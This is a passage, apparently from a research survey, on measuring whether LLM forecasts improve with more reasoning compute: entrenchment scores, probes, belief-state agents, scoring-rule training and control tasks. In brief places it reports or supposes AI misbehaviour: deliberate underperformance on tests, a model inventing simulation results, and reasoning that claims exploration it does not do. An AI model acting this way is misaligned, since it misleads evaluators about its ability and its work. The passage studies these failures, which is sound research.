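With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. A slope of 0.037 is small, but if it stayed constant and pushed forecasts away from 50%, a forecast of 70% would reach about 79% after ten steps.

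He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The results on forecasting questions fit that conclusion, since none of the 18 debate slopes differed significantly from zero. In paper review, however, the debate slopes were on average more than twice as steep as those for chain of thought. A turn in a debate may contain much more text than one step of reasoning, so the slopes for the two methods don't measure quite the same thing.

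The prompts had the expected effect on forecasting. With chain of thought, the slope averaged 0.031 without a special prompt, 0.018 when the prompt told the model to question its opinion, and 0.062 when it told the model to argue only for its existing belief. In paper review, however, that last prompt produced all three negative chain-of-thought slopes. An instruction to be one-sided should not make a model look open-minded, so the score may not always measure what it is supposed to.

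DeepSeek R1 showed significantly less entrenchment than the other five models. It was also the only one trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, as most leading models now are, so results from the other five may not apply well to current models.

On forecasting questions, models and prompts with steeper slopes tended to have worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. He et al. describe this as evidence that entrenchment causes inaccuracy, but the comparison is across setups, so something else, such as a confusing prompt, could cause both. The relationship did not hold for paper review, which they think is because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

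### Errors in the ratings

In this study, GPT-4o supplied the probabilities, not the models being tested. It read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability at every step, and it was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The first rating comes before any reasoning text, so it reflects only GPT-4o's opinion of the question. If later ratings rise, one-sided reasoning may have persuaded GPT-4o without changing the tested model's confidence.

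Random errors in the ratings also push the slope downward, and Akke and colleagues give the size of the bias. If the true beliefs have variance V and each rating has an independent error with variance σ², the measured slope tends toward

(β₁V − σ²) / (V + σ²).

Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the true slope is 0.04, and the ratings have errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. Then β₁V and σ² are both 0.0016, so the measured slope is zero even though the model is entrenching its beliefs. The near-zero slopes for debates about forecasts could therefore hide entrenchment.

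To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues predict the change from the belief one step earlier, because its error is independent of the errors in the two ratings that make up the change. For a simulated agent that updates perfectly, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correction fails if errors persist from step to step, as they might when one model rates a whole chain at once. An error that stays the same throughout the chain cancels out of the change, so it only shrinks the slope toward zero.

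A bias in the other direction is also possible, because GPT-4o saw all the steps in one list and could see how the reasoning ended when it rated the beginning. Suppose this pulled each first rating a tenth of the way toward the last one. In the unpredictable row of the example, a forecast that started at 0.7 would get a first rating of 0.72 if it ended at 0.9 and 0.64 if it ended at 0.1. The slope would then be 0.26 instead of 0. The bias would be smaller for changes between neighbouring steps, but the reported slopes are small too. Ratings from two people and three other models correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because judges who all see the ending could all make the same mistake. Rating each step separately, with the later text hidden, would prevent it.

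### First forecasts that were too hedged

Even with perfect ratings, a positive slope might be a justified correction. Suppose 90% of the statements in the 0.7 group and 10% of those in the 0.3 group are true. The first forecasts are then too hedged, so moving them to 0.9 and 0.1 is correct. The slope is still 1, but the Brier score improves from 0.13 to 0.09. The martingale property fails here because the first forecasts were badly calibrated and the reasoning corrected them.

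An experimenter can separate the two explanations by regressing the outcome minus the first forecast on the first forecast. This gives the slope that good calibration would require, which is 1 for the hedged forecasts and 0 for the calibrated ones. Only the part of the Martingale Score above this slope is evidence of entrenchment.

He and colleagues found that the ratings moved slightly closer to the outcomes on average. This is weak evidence for a justified correction, because they measured closeness by the absolute distance between the probability and the outcome, which rewards overconfidence. In the predictable row of the table, the average distance falls from 0.42 to 0.34 while the Brier score gets worse. The link between steeper slopes and worse Brier scores is better evidence, and on forecasting questions it counts against a justified correction.

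New data may have the opposite effect to reasoning alone. Akke and colleagues had five models choose laboratory experiments in batches, with results arriving after each batch. After the correction for noise, the slopes were negative at every step, which means the models overreacted to the data. Beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones. A model could therefore update too little when reasoning alone and too much when given new data, and a setting that increases both reasoning and searching would mix the two errors.

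### Reading the forecast before the reasoning

Researchers can look for a model's first opinion in its internal activations instead of having a judge guess it. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to read something from them. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate the chance that a model's final answer is right. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, and two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The questions asked for short written answers about news events, and the prompts usually included several articles.

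| Model | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. When the Eternis model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. But its probe and its stated confidence were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, both with a ROC-AUC of about 0.76. The probe was trained on thousands of outcomes, which showed how often such answers are right, and a correction curve fitted to the stated confidence might have achieved much of the same gain. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with a model already trained for calibration, such a correction had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe.

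For the Eternis model, a probe using only activations from the prompt predicted whether the model would be right with a ROC-AUC of about 0.76, so the activations contain this information before the model starts to reason. The probe could be detecting which questions are hard, so this result doesn't show that the model has already chosen an answer.

Sarfati and colleagues recovered the forecast itself with a simpler method on a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They gave it an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer immediately. On 67% of 302 test questions, this answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. The figures were 64% and 56% on two sets of questions from other sources. Stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a correlation of 0.90 across the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

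They also measured how likely the model was to produce each candidate answer. On two-thirds of the questions, reasoning made the leading candidate more likely. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and kept it 72% of the time. The right answer usually wasn't among the candidates, so in most of these cases the model probably lacked a fact.

Early commitment can therefore look different depending on what an experimenter records. Suppose a model picks an answer with 60% confidence before it reasons, and its reasoning only restates the case for that answer. If its stated confidence stays at 60%, the curve is flat. If it treats its own arguments as new evidence, as in the commitment model discussed earlier, its stated confidence might grow to 85% while its accuracy stays the same. In the Eternis model, stated confidence stayed flat while the probability of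 producing the leading answer rose. An experimenter would have seen sharpening there only by using the share of votes across repeated runs as the forecast instead of the stated number.

If the answer is often settled before the model reasons, the model can skip some of its reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier to decide, from the spread of candidate answers, whether the model should answer immediately or reason first. This cut generated tokens by 30–47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy by about two points on the third of the questions with the least spread, and by about four points on each of the other two thirds. The test counted right answers and did not score probabilities, so reasoning could still have made the probabilities better or worse.

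### Sensitivity to evidence

A forecast made before the reasoning can still respond to evidence, because the model has already read the articles in the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompts of the 8B model, giving 1,303 comparisons. The model's stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 of these. In 107 of the 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt.

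They then inserted a fabricated article into 489 prompts. On 81% of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. Across the removals and insertions, the change in a probe's estimate correctly predicted in 84% of cases whether the stated probability would rise or fall. It did so in 78.5% of the 107 removals that left the reasoning unchanged.

These results are also a reason for caution about the Martingale Score. If a forecast can move by more than five points without a visible change in the reasoning, a judge who reads only the reasoning will sometimes miss the move.

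### Why an early answer can still change

Reasoning can still affect a model's answer even when that answer can be predicted before the reasoning begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism. Probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.988 for every model. But when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a version that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

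The models could use what was in their reasoning, but their own reasoning rarely changed the answer, probably because it usually supported the answer they were already going to give. Prompting a model to write out the opposing case might therefore change forecasts that ordinary reasoning does not, though it could change right answers as well as wrong ones.

Early answers are also less common on questions that require calculation. Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the final answer much less well on a logic task, where reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly require recall, probes identified the final answer accurately from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the probes'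 accuracy began near chance and rose gradually. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on the recall questions but only 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

News forecasting with articles in the prompt may resemble recall more than calculation. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right on about 90% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% when they didn't. The larger version of the model may therefore have settled on its forecasts early because the questions were of this kind, and its behavior is weak evidence about forecasts that need several steps of inference.

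### An agent built to revise

Some forecasting systems explicitly build in revision. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a search agent that works in up to ten steps. At each step it records a belief state, which contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It then updates that state after the next search result. The procedure imitates Bayesian updating, but the language model chooses each new probability by judgement.

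To test whether the belief state helps, Murphy compared the agent with a version that searched the same way but kept no such record. Murphy averaged five runs for each of 400 ForecastBench questions and measured performance with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
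|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

The gains came mainly from prediction-market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. Repeating that price would have scored 81.5. Without a belief state, all three models scored lower than this, so their revisions apparently made a good starting forecast worse. With a belief state, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 78.9 to 84.2, equivalent to its Brier score falling from about 0.045 to 0.025. The average spread between its runs also fell, from 0.094 to 0.030. The belief state may have helped by keeping the agent close to the market price unless the agent found good evidence against that price. If so, some attachment to a first forecast is useful when that forecast is good, whereas the agents in the FutureSim anchoring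 experiment held on to a bad one.

An agent may not need to keep the full history of its reasoning. In a smaller test, one version of the agent could see everything it had written and found, while another saw only its latest belief state and search result. The second version scored 2.4 points higher, but the interval ran from −0.17 to 4.36, so there may be no real difference. The result is consistent with a model doing better when it can't reread all of its earlier arguments.

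Applying Bayes' rule directly did worse than relying on the agent's own judgement. Murphy replayed the same evidence for 80 questions, asked a model how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and updated the probability from the ratio of the two ratings. The best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the agent's judgement and 63.1 for the starting forecasts. The method worked best when each result counted for only about a third of its calculated weight, probably because several results often repeat the same information.

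One recorded run shows how uneven revision can be. The agent was forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50%, fell to 5% after its first search, and rose to 65% when it learned of the US president's order to rename the gulf. It stayed at 65% through seven more search steps, then submitted 28%, reasoning that a site with static map images would be slow to update. The site did not make the change in time. The agent missed the point about static maps in its other four runs, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

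Murphy attributes the final drop to the agent putting together concerns it already had, which would make it a revision by thought alone. However, the last search before the drop had returned information about the static maps, so new information may also have contributed. Over the whole run, the squared movement totaled about 0.70, while uncertainty, p(1−p), fell by only 0.05. The same calculation over hundreds of runs could show whether the agent overreacts. Because the agent records its own probability at every step, researchers could also compute the Martingale Score without a judge. To measure the effect of thinking alone, they would need the agent to restate its probability after further reasoning with no new search.

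## How to tell why a curve is flat or moves without improving

At least seven explanations are possible when a forecast stays at 60% as inference compute grows a hundredfold, and only one is that the evidence doesn't settle whether the event will happen. The curve looks the same in every case, so an experimenter needs another observation to tell the explanations apart.

1. The uncertainty may be empirical. New evidence should then improve the forecast while extra thinking does not, and the same model should sharpen on calculations at the same budgets. This can make the explanation likely but never certain, because a probability can stay flat for any finite time and still converge later.
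2. The budget may be smaller than the problem needs. The curve should then bend at a larger budget. A cheaper check is to give the model part of the work already done, such as a party's total number of safe seats instead of a list of districts. The total follows from the list, so it adds no evidence, and a forecaster that had finished its reasoning would not move.
3. The model may not use the extra budget. It may stop early, which token counts reveal, or spend the tokens defending an answer it already had. In the second case its reasoning contains no new intermediate results.
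4. Averaging may hide the doubt. The single runs then differ widely while their mean stays put.
5. A Markov chain may be stuck. Chains that start from different points then settle at different values.
6. Training may have taught the model to hedge. It should then also hedge on easy calculations that it always gets right, and a correction curve fitted to past outcomes should improve its forecasts at every budget.
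7. The model may be underperforming deliberately, in which case its score should depend on what the prompt tells it about the purpose of the test.

The check in the second item can mislead if the experimenter picks only steps that favour one side. For example, listing one party's safe seats but not the other's would raise the forecast for the listed party by drawing attention to it. Choosing the steps by a fixed rule avoids this.

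A model's own description of its effort is poor evidence for the third item. Akke and colleagues examined 13,550 reasoning traces from models choosing laboratory experiments and rated how much each model intended to explore new options. When the models had only their own reasoning, these ratings had no detectable correlation with how novel or rare their choices were. The correlations became positive when the models had a statistical tool that estimates uncertainty. Explicit instructions to explore had no effect. A model may therefore write that it is searching for alternatives without doing so.

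### Hedging learned in training

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested how much a model's use of the probability scale depends on its training. They trained five copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different scoring rule as the reward for each copy. They then tested the copies on 965 other questions, with the relevant news summaries in the prompt, so every copy had the same evidence.

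All five rules are proper, so a model gets its best average score by stating its actual probability. They differ in how strongly they penalize errors in different parts of the probability scale. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The two beta rules are named after their weight curves, which peak at low probabilities for Beta(2,8) and near 50% for Beta(8,8).

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average tokens |
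|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Training with the logarithmic reward cut the calibration error by more than half, although the trained model reasoned for fewer tokens than the original. Much of the original model's error therefore didn't come from empirical uncertainty or too little thinking time. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did. In a statistical breakdown, removing systematic bias accounted for the largest share of the improvement for all five rewards. But training may also have taught the models how often such events happen, which is a kind of evidence, so we can't attribute the whole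 change to correcting a habit.

Beta(8,8) left most of the calibration error in place, and its weight curve may explain why. If an event happens, a forecast of 100% instead of 80% raises the Brier reward by 4% of its full range, but raises the Beta(8,8) reward by less than 0.2% of its range. If the event doesn't happen, the same change lowers the Brier reward by 36% of its range and the Beta(8,8) reward by less than 1%. Training with Beta(8,8) therefore gives a model almost no incentive to get probabilities near either end of the scale right.

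The ranking of the other rules is less certain, because Turtel and colleagues trained each copy only once in the main comparison. When they repeated the logarithmic training with three random seeds, the calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063. The copy that reasoned longest had the worst Brier score of the five, but its reward also differed, so the extra reasoning may not be the cause.

### Control questions

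An experimenter can't know in advance how much of the doubt about an election more computation could remove. With control questions, the kind of uncertainty is known, so the experimenter can see how the same model uses the same compute budgets when the right response is known.

Forecasts of random events, such as the die roll and urn draw from the discussion of power sampling, should stay the same at every compute budget.

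As the token budget grows, a model's probabilities should sharpen on short calculations before long ones. For example, the question could be whether the middle digit of a product is even, first for pairs of two-digit numbers, then four-digit, then eight-digit. The last digit would be a bad choice because finding it takes only one small multiplication, however long the numbers are. The results show roughly how much calculation the model can do with each budget. If it can work out the four-digit problems with 2,000 tokens and the eight-digit ones with 10,000, a flat forecast over that range isn't due to a general failure to use extra tokens.

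Pseudorandom bits are the hardest control. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits that looks like coin tosses. The seed determines every bit, so by Shannon's measure the string contains only as much uncertainty as the seed. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) shows that for an observer with limited computing time, the string's uncertainty is nearly the maximum possible for its length.

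Suppose the prompt contains the program and the first 256 bits of its output from a 128-bit seed, and the question is whether the next bit is a 1. Almost certainly only one seed fits those 256 bits, so unlimited compute would settle the question. But without a shortcut, finding the seed means searching about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, which could take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion per second. The right forecast at any feasible budget is therefore 50%, as for a coin toss, even though the uncertainty comes entirely from limited compute.

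Each extra bit in the seed doubles the search, so the experimenter can adjust the difficulty by changing the seed's length. A laptop can quickly check the million or so possible 20-bit seeds, but a model without a code tool can't. Giving the model the seed also distinguishes the pseudorandom bit from the coin toss. The seed can be deduced from the bits already in the prompt, so it adds essentially no evidence, but it lets the model compute the answer. No such step exists for a fair coin. For a real event, an experimenter usually doesn't know which step would help the model in the way the seed does.

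### A task with a known posterior

Controls with yes-or-no answers can't show whether a model reaches the right hedged probability on a complicated problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) introduces a task that can, called ProteinWorld, which is a set of invented worlds with fictional proteins. The prompt gives the probability of each protein before any experiment, the exact distributions of its properties, and the results of some experiments. The model then states the probability of each protein. Because the prompt specifies everything, a program can calculate the correct posterior. A test of the Scientist AI Predictor would need problems of this kind.

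The main tests used five worlds with eight proteins each and allowed up to six experiments per run. Without reasoning, every model's probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. The models also chose their own experiments, and by the end they gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did.

A smaller example with four proteins shows the typical error. After one measurement, the correct posterior was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B gave them 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct figures, so in this case sharpening was the right response to more compute.

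The reasoning traces also show two causes of a plateau. Some runs used up their budget before the last step of the calculation and returned a partly updated answer, so a larger budget would have helped. Others reached the correct posterior and then rechecked it for thousands of tokens, and their curves would be flat because there was nothing left to compute.

In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior, and the practical method is to simulate the world many times. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but without a code tool it described a simulation it could not run and made up the results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations that ruled out two proteins altogether. With a code tool, it wrote a correct simulation. The table shows one example with two experimental results. The last row is calculated from the correct posterior, on Brier's original scale from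 0 to 2.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

A forecaster who admitted ignorance by giving each protein 25% would have scored 0.75, much better than the answer based on the invented simulation. That answer was also by far the sharpest, so anyone who judged progress by sharpness would have preferred it to the correct one.

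This example comes from a single instance, and Gemma did not invent a simulation in the same situation. ProteinWorld also compared reasoning on with reasoning off, so it doesn't trace a curve over several budgets. But the example shows that a plateau can depend on the kind of computation available. Without code, Gemini might have stayed wrong at any practical number of tokens.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of plateau in *OpenEstimate*, where changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini had no meaningful effect on the quality of its estimates. The October 2025 benchmark asks models for a probability distribution for each of 178 statistics that few people are likely to have published, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

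A little data helped more. Renda and colleagues compared o4-mini's estimates with estimates made from a few records drawn at random from the relevant group. Against five records, o4-mini was closer to the truth for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. Against 20 records, the figures fell to 47%, 49% and 13%. This fits the first explanation on the list, that missing evidence limits the forecast.

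The estimates still contained errors that data alone would not necessarily fix. All the model families tended to overestimate, and in two of the three subjects their stated uncertainty didn't reliably indicate their accuracy. Better reasoning or training might correct such errors, so the plateau may not be the best achievable score.

### Predicting two answers at once

Another way to separate chance from ignorance is to ask the model for the probability of two results together. The probability that a fair coin lands heads is 0.5, and so is the probability of yes when a question has a fixed yes-or-no answer and the model has no idea which it is. But the probability that two tosses both land heads is 0.25, while the probability that two experts who know the answer both say yes is still 0.5, because they always agree.

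Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. The model learns from pairs of independent answers to the same question, and may look at one answer while predicting the other. If it already knows the true distribution of answers, looking doesn't help. The measure of its ignorance is

V = P(both yes) − P(yes)²,

which is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the unknown fixed answer. A coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chances of each, is in between. Two heads then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, so V is 0.16.

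Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between its stated probability and the true one. The total uncertainty then divides into chance and ignorance, much as it did for the Predictor's rain forecast. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026), the ignorance term is the variance of the true probability among questions to which the model gives the same forecast. For the biased coin, the total of 0.25 is the sum of 0.09 from chance and 0.16 from ignorance.

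The method worked well on small photographs that more than 50 people had labelled. Some of the photographs are ambiguous to people, while others are hard only for the model. The best pair model predicted a squared gap of 0.054, and the actual gap was 0.052. On a harder version with scrambled pictures, it predicted 0.153, and the actual gap was 0.150. The disagreement among eight ordinary networks gave an estimate of 0.014 on both versions, although their actual gap rose from 0.053 to 0.148. Agreement between separately trained models was therefore a poor sign that the gap was small.

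In another experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about individual digits of π, but it hadn't learned the 2,506th digit. It assigned about four times as much probability to "Sure, that's six" once it had seen the same statement as the first answer, which would have told someone who knew the digit nothing new.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tests a related idea by putting an answer in the prompt. It uses a small model trained on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and some with random ones. The model copied the supplied answer, even a wrong one, when the question had a fixed answer, but ignored it when the question had a random answer.

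In a compute test, V measured at a single budget can't show whether more thinking would help. It is above zero both for the coin of unknown bias, where only more tosses would help, and for an unfinished multiplication, where more thinking would. The experimenter can separate these cases by measuring V at several budgets. For the multiplication, V should fall to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1, while for the coin it should stay at 0.16.

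The method fails for events that happen only once, such as an election, because nobody can observe a second, independent result under the same conditions. If the one result were recorded twice, every pair would agree, V would equal p(1−p), and the method would classify all the uncertainty as ignorance, even for a single coin toss. One could pair similar elections instead, but the measure would then depend on which elections count as similar. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) lists the need for several independent answers per question as the main limitation of its own, more general method.

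### When the probabilities move but the score does not

If a curve moves without improving, the movement could be noise, overconfidence or a real gain too small to detect. The following procedure separates these explanations as far as the data allow.

1. Collect the evidence once and give the model the same file at every budget, with search switched off. Keep the wording, any extremizing factor and the rule for combining runs the same.
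2. Choose at least four budgets, each several times the last, and record the tokens the model actually generates.
3. Run each question about ten times at each budget, in separate conversations, with control questions mixed in.
4. At each budget, calculate the Brier score, the calibration error and the mean of p(1−p).
5. Compare the movement between budgets with the fall in p(1−p).

The separate conversations in the third step prevent the model from copying its earlier forecast. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of logically related events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of cases for almost every model and type of inconsistency. When they asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that can see its previous answers may look stable because it repeats them without working them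 out again.

Noise between runs distorts the fifth step. The excess movement for a change from p to q is (2p−1)(p−q), and an error in p biases its average because p appears in both brackets. The experimenter can correct this by splitting the ten low-budget runs into two halves, then using the mean of one half for p in the first bracket and the mean of the other half for p in the second. The errors in the two means are independent, so they don't add a bias.

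Suppose the halves average 0.72 and 0.68, and the high-budget runs average 0.80. The product is 0.44 × (−0.12) ≈ −0.053. A positive average product over many questions means that the model tends to move back toward 50%, and a negative one means that it tends to move away. A negative average, like a positive Martingale Score, may reflect a justified correction, so the experimenter must also check the Brier score.

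Augenblick and Rabin advise using the usual significance test on this average only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. If the average squared change is 0.01, that takes 300 questions. A single question can sometimes show too much movement if the model revises its forecast many times. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total movement of 2.69, and eight swings between 20% and 80% come to 2.88. There is no matching test for too little movement, and one question can't show that a forecaster is irrational even if the forecast never moves.

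Where the correct posterior is known, as in ProteinWorld, the comparison can identify the kind of error. Augenblick and Rabin worked out how four biases differ from ideal updating as evidence arrives in steps. A forecaster that neglects its prior moves too much and ends less certain than it should. One that gives its prior far too much weight moves too little and ends too certain. One that overreacts to the evidence moves too much and ends too certain, and one that underreacts moves too little and ends less certain than it should. An experimenter could check whether a larger compute budget reduces any of these errors.

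### How many questions the test needs

Small gains require many questions. For each question, take the squared error at the high budget minus the squared error at the low one. If these paired differences have a standard deviation s, the number of independent questions needed to detect an average gain d is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With s = 0.10 and a gain of d = 0.01, n = 7.84 × 100 = 784 questions. Halving the gain to 0.005 quadruples the number of questions needed to 3,136. With only 100 questions, the smallest gain the test would reliably detect is 0.028.

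A simple case shows where a standard deviation near 0.10 could come from. Suppose the right probability is 0.3 and extra thinking moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0.3. The squared error rises by 0.13 if the event happens and falls by 0.07 if it doesn't. It falls by 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation of the change is 0.092 because the change depends so heavily on whether the event happens. If the correct posterior is known, the experimenter can measure the forecast's distance from it and see the improvement on a single question.

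Real score differences may vary more. The confidence interval that Turtel and colleagues report for the difference between their Brier-trained model and the original implies a standard deviation s of about 0.155, even after they averaged the scores of five runs per question. With that s, detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 1,900 questions. Scores from one model at two budgets may differ less than scores from two separately trained models, so a pilot study should estimate s first.

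The formula also assumes the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five about the same event, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 784 to about 1,411.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the curve is flat. With 784 independent questions and s = 0.10, the 95% interval extends about 0.007 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out a gain of 0.01. With 100 questions, the interval would extend about 0.02 on either side, and the same estimate would not rule out that gain.

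The table assumes fixed evidence, repeated runs and enough questions, except in its last row.

| Result pattern | Permitted inference |
|---|---|
| Forecasts sharpen, the Brier score improves, and dice and urns stay put | Extra thinking removed some computational uncertainty |
| Forecasts stay flat while control calculations sharpen, and worked steps don't move the forecasts | The remaining doubt is probably empirical, but it could need far more computation, like a pseudorandom bit |
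| Forecasts and control calculations both stay flat | The model isn't using the budget or the budget is too small, so the result doesn't show what kind of doubt remains |
| Forecasts stay flat until the prompt includes a worked step, then improve | Computational uncertainty remains |
| The mean stays flat but single runs differ widely | Many runs miss what the evidence supports, and more runs won't fix that |
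| Chains from different starting points settle at different values | At least one chain hasn't converged, so the flat stretch carries no information about the posterior |
| One correction curve, fitted to other questions, improves the forecasts at every budget | Part of the hedging or bias comes from training |
| Dice and urns sharpen along with the forecasts | The method itself produces at least some of the sharpness |
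| Forecasts sharpen and the Brier score gets worse | Extra thinking produced overconfidence |
| Forecasts become less sharp and the Brier score improves | Extra thinking corrected earlier overconfidence |
| Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty after the noise correction, and the Brier score stays the same | The model revises its forecasts without learning anything detectable |
| The interval for the Brier difference includes both zero and a worthwhile gain | None until there are more questions |
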